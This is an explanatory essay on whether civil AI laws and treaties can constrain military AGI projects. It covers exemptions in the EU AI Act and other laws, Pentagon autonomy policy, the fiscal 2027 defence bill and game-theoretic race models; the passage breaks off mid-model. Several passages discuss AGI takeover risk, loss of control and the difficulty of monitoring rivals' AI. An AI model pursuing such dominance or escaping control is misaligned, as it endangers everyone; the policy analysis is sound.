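# Whether civil regulation and treaties can constrain military AI development

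## The argument that militaries would ignore limits on AI

Civil regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) is law that civilian authorities make and enforce on companies and civilian bodies. Armed forces also build, buy and use AI, but several AI laws contain a military exemption, a clause that excludes defence or national-security activity. Treaties could in principle cover this activity, because a state that signs one can commit its armed forces too. Many people who doubt that anyone can limit AI development expect neither regulation nor treaties to work. They argue that governments would exempt their militaries from any limit or break it in secret, so rules on companies would only change who builds the most powerful systems.

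The argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for dealing with the dangers of AGI, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) contrast it with narrow AI, which reaches human level only in particular domains such as chess or arithmetic. An AGI would also handle domains new to it. Some older texts call much the same thing strong AI. A private AGI project is a company's effort to build AGI, rather than a state's.

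Armed forces adopted narrow AI and robotics long ago. *Accelerating AI* (McGinnis, 2010) reports that the United States had ten Predator drones in use in 2001 and 180 at the end of 2007. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) see faster invention, rather than such weapons, as the main reason a state might want AGI. A country slightly behind in drones can still deter or defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones. Faster invention would upset this balance. AGI could do AI research itself, with each generation of systems designing the next, a process known as an intelligence explosion. If a state launched an AI version of the Manhattan Project and reached AGI a few months before its rivals, it could gain a lead of many generations of technology, provided the speed-up was large. Such a lead is much more likely than any single new weapon to let the state disarm its nuclear-armed rivals safely.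 Shulman and Armstrong consider gaps of months or years plausible because the first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, even though spies in the Manhattan Project helped the Soviet Union.

All of this depends on the size of the speed-up. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, James Fearon contends that AGI will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability. But the argument about militaries requires only that leaders believe in the advantage, or fear that a rival does, and some military writing already takes the race for granted. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, predicts that AGI will arrive within a decade or sooner and calls for a philosophy of war with which the "Free World" can win.

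A government that wants to restrain such systems can limit either their development or their use. A development limit restricts what anyone may build or train. The usual example is a cap on training compute, the computing power used to train a system, which engineers measure in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips. A use limit restricts what people may do with a system that already exists, such as a ban on some autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. An army could fully obey such a ban and still build AGI for code-breaking or weapons design, while a compute cap would not affect a drone that runs on a small model. Writers do not always separate the two kinds of limit (McGinnis argues in the same few pages against giving up research towards strong AI and against banning robots from the battlefield), but the argument about militaries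 and AGI concerns development limits.

### Four premises and two conclusions

People usually make the argument in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. Law: rules on companies do not bind armed forces.
2. Motive: states will not accept treaty limits on their militaries, or will accept them and then break them.
3. Detection: other states would not notice the breaches.
4. Capability: a military could build AGI without the regulated companies.

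Therefore, regulating private AGI projects does not prevent AGI.

If a country regulates only its companies, the argument rests on its premises about law and capability, because the military may continue openly. The premises about motive and detection are meant to answer defenders of regulation who say that a treaty could bind the military too. A state may refuse to sign, in which case it has nothing to hide and detection is irrelevant. Or it may sign and run a covert project in breach of the treaty, and then the argument also depends on whether anyone would find out.

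The conclusion follows if even one state is willing to break the limits and also has the chips and engineers to build AGI. It doesn't follow if the states willing to cheat are not the ones able to build it.

The premises also need different kinds of evidence. Testing the claim about law means reading the scope clauses of statutes and treaties. The claim about motive depends on what leaders stand to gain and how states have behaved under earlier arms treaties, so the evidence is partly theory and partly analogy. The claim about detection is technical and depends on the observable signs of a large AI project (electricity use, chip purchases, the movements of well-known researchers) and on what intelligence services have caught or missed in the past. The claim about capability requires something like an inventory of money, chips and skilled people, and of who controls them, which changes from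 year to year. Strong evidence for one premise doesn't support the others, so showing that a given law doesn't cover armies, for instance, doesn't show that they could build AGI.

The argument has two versions with different conclusions. The weak version concludes that regulating private AGI projects is futile. The strong version concludes that it is harmful, because it hands AGI to the least open builder. Besides the four premises, the strong version assumes that a military or a foreign government would build AGI less openly or less carefully than a company would. It also assumes that regulation would restrain companies, since otherwise it would not shift AGI development to anyone else. A critic therefore cannot consistently claim both that the rules would have no effect and that they would make matters worse. The weak conclusion is ambiguous, because regulation could delay AGI without preventing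 it. Few people would call a rule futile if it delayed AGI by ten years.

### Secrecy and the temptation to cheat

McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, was replying to Bill Joy, the former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, who had called in 2000 for "relinquishment", the abandonment of technologies that could lead to strong AI. McGinnis objects that any such programme has to become a specific set of legal prohibitions. He thinks a country is unlikely to adopt them alone, and that if the United States did, rogue nations would have even more incentive to continue. He argues that a ban adopted by all countries together would face the same obstacles as nuclear disarmament, and points to Iran and North Korea. In his judgment, international institutions cannot verify that countries are keeping an agreement even on nuclear weapons.

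McGinnis argues that AI would be even harder to limit than nuclear weapons. A nuclear bomb depends on few technologies, while strong AI has many possible routes and researchers will probably find more. Building a bomb also takes substantial infrastructure and usually the resources of a state, but AI research "can be done in a garage" or by institutions no richer than colleges. Joy had suggested that scientists swear an oath not to do dangerous AI research, but McGinnis expects many governments to forbid their scientists from keeping it, because advances in computing matter too much to national defence.

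If AI can be developed in a garage, a government could hardly enforce a ban on its own residents, as McGinnis himself says. The enforcement problem therefore extends to many groups besides militaries. In his essay, militaries differ from other evaders in their motive.

Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise an argument from the economist James Miller's book *Singularity Rising* (2012). In their summary, a state losing the race to AGI might value being first so highly that it would launch a nuclear first strike, even if most of its own population died. Every nation would want to avoid that outcome, but a secret AGI programme would be so easy to run that most might break a treaty against it anyway. On this view, poor detection is part of why states would cheat, so better detection would deter violations as well as expose them.

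These early texts offer little support for the claim about secrecy. McGinnis cites no source for the garage example, and Sotala and Yampolskiy cite only McGinnis and Miller when they repeat that AGI needs much less infrastructure than nuclear weapons. However, they add that cutting-edge research tends to require major investments, which even a less elaborate form of surveillance might detect.

More recent writers focus on the difficulty of judging how far a rival's project has got, rather than the difficulty of finding it. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* contrasts AI with the first Soviet nuclear test, after which British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters. Progress in AI leaves no such clear evidence, and the cheap, capable models of Chinese companies such as DeepSeek came as a shock. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence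 Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (August 2025) makes a similar argument against Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a scheme in which states would deter one another from rushing to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by threatening to sabotage the attempt. The scheme depends on states observing each other's progress, which the commentary argues is harder to do reliably than the scheme's proponents admit. This claim is narrower than McGinnis's, since a state might know exactly where a rival's data centres are and still misjudge what is running in them.

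### Whether a failed ban is worse than none

The remark about armed forces that comes closest to this argument is in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*. Goertzel and Pitt (2012) write that the US military will not give up its AI-based planning and scheduling systems, because it could not use its resources effectively without them. They also write that Wall Street firms will not give up automated trading while foreign competitors keep it, that nobody will force search engines back to the technology of 1997, and that a legal limit on the intelligence of video-game characters would be absurd. Goertzel and Pitt concede that all of these are narrow AI, but reply that no one can say where narrow AI ends and AGI begins. They cite a workshop of a dozen AGI experts, which set out largely to devise tests for this and reached no definitive conclusion. The military example is therefore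 about dual-use technology, which serves both civilian and military purposes, and the difficulty of drafting a ban that would spare logistics software, rather than about whether the military would obey one.

Goertzel and Pitt make that prediction elsewhere in the paper, about nations in general. They imagine an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that makes human-level AGI seem near to the public and politicians. Some states might then ban the technology while others hurried to develop it, and research would move faster than negotiations. A breach of an AGI ban would also be much harder to discover than a nuclear test, which has physical effects that other countries can observe from a distance. The one exception they allow is if severe technical bottlenecks slowed progress from the Sputnik moment to full AGI, which might give states time to build a system of treaties like the one for nuclear weapons.

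They conclude from this that if states systematically violated an international ban, it would move AGI development from cooperative developed countries to "rogue nations", slow it down somewhat, and perhaps lower the odds that the first AGI came from people who cared about its ethics. By their own account, then, even a failed ban would delay AGI somewhat. They also had a stake in the matter, since both were working on OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that a ban on AGI research would have stopped.

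McGinnis states the strong conclusion more bluntly, arguing that regulating AI research would end up "empowering the worst nations on earth". He wants the US government to fund research into friendly AI through peer-reviewed grants, like those of the National Institutes of Health, while continuing to develop computerised weapons.

In both texts, the feared developer is a foreign one. McGinnis trusts the United States and other advanced industrial nations with military AI. But the argument that a government would regulate its companies while its own military took over development in secret requires comparing a company with a military in the same country. Goertzel and Pitt's comparison of open and closed development is of some use here. They argue that outsiders cannot find the flaws in a closed project's design, and that its leaders may lose control of it to a rival faction, brute force or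 a defector. However, they call their preference for openness an intuition and accept that terrorists could copy an open project. Many private AGI projects are also closed, so these risks are not limited to militaries.

### Why leaders might cooperate after all

Carl Shulman accepted much of the pessimism about detection but still saw some prospect of cooperation. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, his *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) argued that AGI would be so destabilising that world leaders might cooperate more than usual. His later paper with Armstrong explains why the incentives could differ from the nuclear case. States can tolerate the threat from one more nuclear power, because deterrence is fairly stable and the existing powers protect their allies. An intelligence explosion anywhere would expose every state either to an accident that threatened all of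 humanity or to the military dominance of whoever controlled it. States therefore have more to gain from a treaty on AI than from one on nuclear weapons.

States would also find an agreement on AI harder to keep. Shulman and Armstrong expect that verification would require "incredibly intrusive" monitoring of scientists and computers throughout the territory of every member. States can impose sanctions on a country that breaks a nuclear agreement, but a country that secretly achieved an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to withstand them, so other states would have to detect the breach before it succeeded. Shulman suggests that early AI systems might help with this. They could sift surveillance data, or act as inspectors that see everything in a rival's facilities but can report only treaty violations, which would protect state secrets.

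Sotala and Yampolskiy counter this with Mark Gubrud's argument that automation could make countries more self-reliant and cooperation harder. They grant most of the sceptics' case: a single nation that stays out might cause a catastrophe, states have found it very hard to cooperate on nuclear disarmament and climate change, and a limit on AGI research might spur other countries to go faster. They still support regulation, because states have brought many technologies under international rules and an AGI arms race looks like one of the worst possible scenarios, one that even people who doubt regulation will work should try to avoid. In effect, they weigh a poor chance of success against a very bad alternative. However, they reject abandoning AGI permanently as unworkable, because no general, multi-use technology has ever been permanently abandoned.

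### A moratorium that includes militaries

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took the worry that militaries would ignore limits as a reason for a wider ban. In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky's reply in *TIME* magazine, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries.

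Yudkowsky proposed a limit on development. States would shut down the large clusters of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train AI systems), cap the compute anyone could use to train a system, and lower the cap as training methods became more efficient. They would also track every GPU sold and immediately make agreements to keep the prohibited work from moving abroad. If a country outside the agreement built a GPU cluster, he argued, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, and should fear a breach of the moratorium more than a war between nations.

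Yudkowsky thus grants that rules on companies alone would not be enough, but he disputes the premise that a state could gain a military advantage from superhuman AI. He believes that anyone who builds it under anything like present conditions will kill everyone on Earth, including the builder's own citizens. A government that shares this belief has a reason to bind its own armed forces. Other governments still have the motives that McGinnis and Miller described, and for them Yudkowsky relies on chip tracking and the threat of force. Later draft treaties have also covered states' own projects.

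## What AI law requires of armed forces

The premise that rules on companies do not bind armed forces is the easiest of the four to check. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), usually called the AI Act, is the most comprehensive AI law so far. It puts duties on providers, which develop AI and bring it to the EU market, and on deployers, which use it in their work.

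### The exemption in the EU AI Act

The Act's military exemption is in Article 2(3), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces on its page *Article 2 Scope*. The Act does not apply to AI systems marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies to everyone, private contractors as well as ministries. It also covers systems outside the EU market whose output is used in the EU only for these purposes, such as a targeting system that runs in the United States and sends its results to a European army.

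Whether a system is exempt depends on its purpose. Armies have no general exemption, and because the clause applies only "where and in so far" as the purpose is military, the same system can be exempt in one use and regulated in another. Some uses are hard to classify. Software that picks out targets plainly has a military purpose, but it's less clear that software has one when it ranks applicants for a clerical job in a defence ministry.

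*Recital 24*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the EU's reasons for leaving defence to its member states, and they are mostly about jurisdiction. Under the EU treaties, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. Defence policy is subject to public international law, which the recital calls "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. The recital also cites the special operational needs of national security work. Any member state can still write its own rules for military AI.

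The boundary may also move. According to an analysis on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, negotiators settled the exemption in the final stages of their talks, and a future ruling could bring the Act's scope back into line with earlier EU case law. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that governments could not take surveillance duties on telecoms companies outside EU law just by invoking national security. According to the same analysis, other laws may limit the exemption, and national security, which the Act exempts, is hard to separate in practice from public security, which it covers. This uncertainty mainly affects police and intelligence work, and a ruling on it would probably not bring military weapons under the Act.

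A military system also falls under the Act when it is used for civilian purposes, even temporarily. Recital 24 includes humanitarian work among these purposes, so the Act would apply if an army lent its software for analysing drone images to rescue workers after a flood. Whoever uses the system for the civilian purpose must make sure that it complies, unless it already does. A system marketed for both military and civilian purposes is covered from the start. But a civilian product that an army adopts for military purposes is exempt in that use, whether or not the army modifies it.

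### Three ways an army could get a model

The simplest case is a company that sells the same general-purpose model to the public and to an army. Because the product has a civilian purpose, the company must comply with the Act in full, despite its army contract. The army, however, can use the product for military ends without taking on a deployer's duties. If the Act required a bank to have a person oversee some use of the system, the army would not have to do so for its military use.

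The company also has duties for the model itself. The Act treats a general-purpose model, which can perform a wide range of tasks, as a component of AI systems rather than as a system. Providers must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk", and its provider must then also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. An army that buys the public version therefore gets a model that has gone through a civilian safety process, even though the Act places no duty on the army.

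The law is less clear when a company adapts a general-purpose model for the army alone. The finished system is exempt because its only purpose is military. But the exemption in Article 2(3) mentions only "AI systems", while the model duties apply to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the market, and a sale to a single customer can count as doing so. The same article's exclusions for scientific research and for development before release refer to "AI systems or AI models", so the drafters evidently could have exempted models here too. On a literal reading, then, a company that supplies a general-purpose model only to a defence ministry still owes the model duties.

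A government lawyer could reply, with good reason, that Article 2(3) also says the Act shall not "affect the competences of the Member States concerning national security", whichever body a state entrusts with the work, and that this reservation isn't limited to systems. It would be odd to exempt a military system while forcing its maker to publish a summary of the data used to train the model inside it. The literal reading fits the wording better, but the government's reading fits the purpose better, and only the Court of Justice could settle the matter. In practice, the dispute would often concern only the version adapted for military use, because if the original model is also on sale to the public, its provider owes the duties for it anyway. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies another firm's model generally becomes a provider itself only if the modification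 uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

A model that a defence ministry trains from scratch and keeps for military use falls outside the Act for several independent reasons. Its purpose is exclusively military. The ministry never places it on the market, so the Act's duties for models do not apply. The exclusion for research, testing and development before release covers training, and the national security reservation covers the whole project. This case matters most for AGI, and the premise about law is correct here.

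However, most of these reasons are not specific to armed forces. A company that trained a very large model and used it only for its own research could also avoid many of the Act's duties, because it would not have placed the model on the market. The Act also doesn't cap the compute that anyone may use, and its threshold of 10^25 FLOP triggers safety duties rather than a ban. The Act is therefore weak evidence about how a development limit would treat armed forces, since it doesn't impose such a limit even on companies.

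### Exemptions in other AI laws

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature its framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law, including human rights law. The defence clause has no such condition: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." This nearly repeats a sentence in the organisation's founding statute of 1949. The Council of Europe has never had authority over defence, so the clause reveals little about whether its members would accept limits on military AI in some other forum.

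The United Nations has drawn a similar line. When the General Assembly established an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, it confined the panel to the non-military domain. The panel's 40 experts assess evidence and cannot bind anyone, so the restriction exempts armies only from scrutiny. It still matters for a future treaty, because the closest thing to a shared scientific authority on AI has no mandate to study the projects that governments are most likely to hide. Diplomats discuss autonomous weapons in separate talks.

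In the United States, the main laws on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. These developers must report critical safety incidents to a state office, and the largest must also publish a safety framework. The law contains no general military exemption, so a company that supplies the armed forces remains subject to it. But the law does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A general wish for secrecy would not meet that test, but a contract term that the company could not keep while obeying California law would. The federal government helps write these contracts, so it could include such terms.

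New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also places safety and reporting duties on large developers. Neither state could regulate the armed forces directly, because the Supreme Court has long held that a state may not regulate the federal government's operations without the consent of Congress. In the US, only federal law could cap the compute that the military uses to train AI models.

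China reaches much the same result because its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply only to companies that offer the technology to the public in mainland China. The measures do not cover organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a military laboratory that uses its models only internally needs no special exemption. China's Data Security Law of 2021 explicitly leaves rules on military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

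These laws largely leave an army's own conduct unregulated. A company keeps its duties under them even if an army is among its customers, although California's contract clause comes close to exempting it. The lawmakers' limited powers also explain much of this pattern. The EU, the Council of Europe and the American states have little or no authority over defence, unlike a national legislature.

### The Pentagon's own rule on autonomous weapons

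Civilians can also bind armed forces through laws written specifically for the military. Legislatures set military budgets, and in many countries they also regulate what the armed forces buy and how they may fight. The AI Act's exclusion of armies therefore doesn't rule out covering them in other laws.

The best-known American rule on military AI is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, a department policy rather than a statute. Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, controls that trained operators can understand, and a way to switch functions on and off.

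The directive requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons at two stages. Before formal development starts, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before the armed forces field it, the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman, and the under secretary for acquisition must approve it. The directive does not require a human to approve every attack, though people often describe it that way (Horowitz, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who had the task of updating the directive, calls that requirement a myth.

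The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from this review, including weapons that act on targets a person has chosen and defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles or drones under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need", as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. In 2019, seven years after the Pentagon issued the directive, a spokesperson told the same outlet that no weapon had yet had to undergo the review. Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions or officials had waived the review for those that did. Neither explanation is good evidence that the rule had restrained anything by then, although it may have discouraged some proposals.

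The directive would do even less to limit AGI. It covers weapon systems and expressly excludes cyber capabilities and autonomous systems that aren't weapons. Its requirement for approval before formal development limits development only narrowly, because it applies to a missile or a drone, not to training a general model.

The Pentagon now regards even these rules as out of date. At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 19 May 2026, reported by The Cipher Brief, Senator Joni Ernst discussed the group that develops and fields large numbers of drones, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. She noted that its proposed budget would rise from $225 million to $55 billion in one year, and asked whether the policy was keeping pace. "It absolutely needs updating," replied Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, citing the threat from adversaries and the lessons of the war with Iran.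 He wanted autonomous systems that could find mines in the Strait of Hormuz, and interceptors in space that might hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch. He also expected the policy to change more often.

On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year afterwards. The new version must fit a policy of adopting AI faster and "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The same policy requires AI to be reliable and controllable, and it keeps commanders accountable for respecting civil liberties. The order does not necessarily mean that the Pentagon will drop the requirement of human judgment, but the Pentagon both writes the directive and must obey it, and President Trump wants it to move faster.

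Trump used NSPM-11 to rescind the Biden administration's memorandum on the same subject, along with its associated guidance. In October 2024 that guidance had barred agencies from using AI to remove human control over decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Because the ban rested on guidance under a presidential memorandum, Trump could withdraw it without asking Congress. NSPM-11 also creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court. *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (Vincent, 2026) reported that a senator wrote to the Pentagon in June to ask how a revised directive would guard against the risks of autonomous weapons and AI-generated targeting advice. He could request answers but could not compel any particular rule, which would require Congress to legislate.

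### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

Congress had a chance to do so in 2026 through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that authorises the Pentagon's programmes and sets policy for them. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version that would put much of Directive 3000.09 into statute. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes its provisions. The bill would require that people can supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene and take manual control. The weapon would have to record how it selected its targets, and the Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures and near misses. The bill would also ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

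A statute would be more durable than the Biden guidance, because no later president could rescind a statute alone. The law has also become a more important limit on how the Pentagon uses AI, now that it asks companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The text largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. Legislators from both parties were willing, at least at this stage, to write binding rules for their own armed forces during a competition with China.

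But these limits apply to use, and they are rather permissive. The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies. It left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate proposal to ban AI in nuclear targeting. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the text does not specify what human judgment would look like. The Pentagon's testing office would check that the weapons work in realistic conditions, and the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

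The House committee's version went further in one respect, as it would make the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to software that helps people plan operations, develop targets or choose weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change" because the armed forces had used a lot of this software to plan strikes on Iran. Even when a human approves every strike, they may rely on a recommendation whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct. The House bill would also create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

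Both versions would also speed up adoption. The House committee proposed a framework for deploying AI models rapidly, as MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reports. The Senate committee wanted a department-wide system for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and a separate command for autonomous systems, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. None of the provisions in these accounts would cap model size or training compute. They show that Congress is prepared to regulate how the military uses AI but also wants the military to have more of it.

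At the beginning of December 2026, all of this was still a proposal. The House had passed its bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. In the Senate, a motion to open debate had failed eight days earlier, with 50 votes for and 46 against. Democrats blocked it, and their leader cited the military action against Iran and the level of spending rather than AI. In mid-November, Senator Tim Kaine expected the policy and spending bills to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. The two chambers still had to agree on a text and pass it. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the outcome uncertain because Democrats had just won control of both chambers for the next Congress.

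The Pentagon went ahead with a command for autonomous warfare, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced on 30 September. In a memo of 30 November, the officials in charge wrote that if Congress did not legislate, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Vincent also reports that a new command requires authorisation by statute. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, however, the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days. Even then, the Senate must confirm the commander, and the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth described may need new legislation. Congress is slow to write rules for the military, but it has considerable power over military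 funding and appointments.

### How courts treat military judgment

A binding statute still has to be enforced, and American courts are cautious about enforcing general laws that interfere with military operations. An example is *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, which the Supreme Court decided in November 2008. The US Navy was training crews off southern California to find quiet submarines with a type of sonar that can harm whales. Environmental groups sued under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies, including the armed forces, to study the environmental effects of major actions. The Navy had written a 293-page environmental assessment instead of the full impact statement the groups demanded.

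A lower court let the exercises continue under six restrictions. The Navy accepted four and challenged the two that required it to switch off the sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards and to reduce the sonar's power in certain sea conditions. The Supreme Court lifted both. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that courts owe "great deference to the professional judgment of military authorities" about the importance of a military interest. Senior officers had testified that the restrictions would damage the training, and he found that this damage outweighed the possible harm to wildlife and to the people who study it.

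Roberts wrote that "military interests do not always trump other considerations", and the four restrictions that the Navy had accepted stayed in force. The Court ruled on the remedy, in particular on how far a judge should interfere with training while a lawsuit continues, and did not decide whether the Navy had broken the environmental statute. The government also had ways to avoid legal requirements without the courts. President George W. Bush had exempted the exercises from a separate law on coastal protection, and a White House council had declared an emergency to approve alternative arrangements under the environmental statute.

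A lawsuit over a military AGI project would probably be harder to win. The environmental groups knew where and when the Navy was training, and the Navy had published its own estimate of the harm. Anyone challenging a classified training run would first have to learn that it existed, and then show that it had injured them personally. If officers testified that stopping the run would give China the lead, a judge who followed *Winter* would be reluctant to overrule them. A clear ban from Congress, such as a cap on training compute, would help because a judge could apply it without weighing military needs. But Congress would have to leave out the kind of presidential exemption Bush used, and other parts of the government would still have to discover the breach.

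### Effects through suppliers, standards and data

Civil rules can affect armed forces without binding them. The Atlantic Council's *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense* (2025) finds that they do so through suppliers, standards and data. A company that designs a model for civilian customers is unlikely to build a wholly different one for an army, so safety tests and security measures carry over to military use. Technical standards written for civil law can become the normal terms of military purchasing. Privacy and copyright rules affect the data companies train their models on, and therefore what those models can do for any customer.

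American policy makes some of these effects more likely. In NSPM-11, Trump tells national-security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI and to obtain the most advanced models from several vendors. He also orders a policy for AI in national-security systems that should "maximize consistency" with the rules for civilian agencies, "to the extent appropriate". An official may therefore apply a civilian standard to a military system because it already exists and is convenient, although no court could require it.

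The same dependence could extend a development limit to the military. If a law stopped American companies from training models above a certain size, the Pentagon could not buy such models from them. It would have to turn to foreign suppliers, which it would hardly trust, or build its own. NSPM-11 already permits agencies to develop AI internally where commercial products don't suit their security or their missions. But the legal freedom to build AGI is of little use to a ministry without chips and engineers, so the effect of a limit on companies depends on how many of these the state could gather.

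## Why states might race even when both would rather stop

Congress can set limits for the American armed forces, but it will hesitate if it expects China to carry on. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, shows how two governments can end up in a race that neither wants. Suppose two states each decide whether to build AGI or hold back, including in their military projects. In an illustrative set of payoffs, each state gets 3 if both hold back. If one builds alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both build, each gets 1, because both bear the burden of a race and neither gains a lead.

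| | State B holds back | State B builds |
|---|---|---|
| State A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| State A builds | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If state B holds back, state A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. A does better by building in either case, and so does B, so both build and get 1 each when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty that nobody can enforce doesn't help, because each state gains by breaking it whether or not the other keeps it. This reasoning underlies the premise that states will refuse military limits or cheat on them.

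### How danger and detection change the choice

The prisoner's dilemma assumes that building alone is safe. Suppose instead that a lone builder loses control of its AGI with probability p, and that the resulting catastrophe leaves both states with 0. Building alone is then worth 4(1 − p) on average, which is less than 3 once p exceeds 1/4. A state that expects its rival to hold back will now hold back too. But if it expects the rival to build, it still does better by building. (The same danger might hang over a race between two builders, but it would only shrink their payoff of 1, which would stay above 0.)

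Mutual restraint and a race are now both stable, so each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. This is an assurance game, or trust dilemma. A state needs less trust to hold back when the danger, p, is greater. If A thinks B will hold back with probability q, A should hold back when q exceeds 1/(4p). At p = 1/2, A must think B is more likely than not to hold back, and as p falls towards 1/4, A must be almost certain that B will.

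Detection can have a similar effect. Suppose that building is perfectly safe, but that a state catches its rival's breach in time with probability d and starts building too, which returns both to a payoff of 1. Cheating is then worth 4 − 3d on average, which is less than 3 if d exceeds 1/3. Inspectors could therefore miss more than half of all breaches and still deter cheating. However, they must find the breach before the cheat has gained its lead. Building also remains the best reply to a rival that is already building. If leaders also see a 10% chance of catastrophe, the necessary chance of detection falls from 33% to about 23%.

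All these thresholds depend on the payoffs. If a lone builder gets 10 instead of 4, p must exceed 7/10, or d must exceed 7/9, for restraint to hold. A leader who expects AGI to bring world domination will therefore accept much greater risks than one who expects a modest lead.

The example also assumes that a catastrophe is no worse than losing to the rival, and people disagree about that. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warns that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control. By contrast, when Manhattan Project scientists feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, their colleague Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million. In the game, if leaders value a catastrophe at −10 instead of 0, the level of danger at which restraint becomes worthwhile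 falls from 25% to about 7%.

Leaders' decisions to race depend on the risk they believe they face, whatever the true risk may be. In the Perry World House collection, Karl Mueller likewise argues that a leader who fears a rival will soon be able to use AI to disarm his country might attack first, even if no AI could actually do this.

### How competition erodes safety

So far the danger has been a fixed number, but builders partly choose how much risk to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Several teams, which could be companies or states, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

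Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. At full enmity (e = 1), a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

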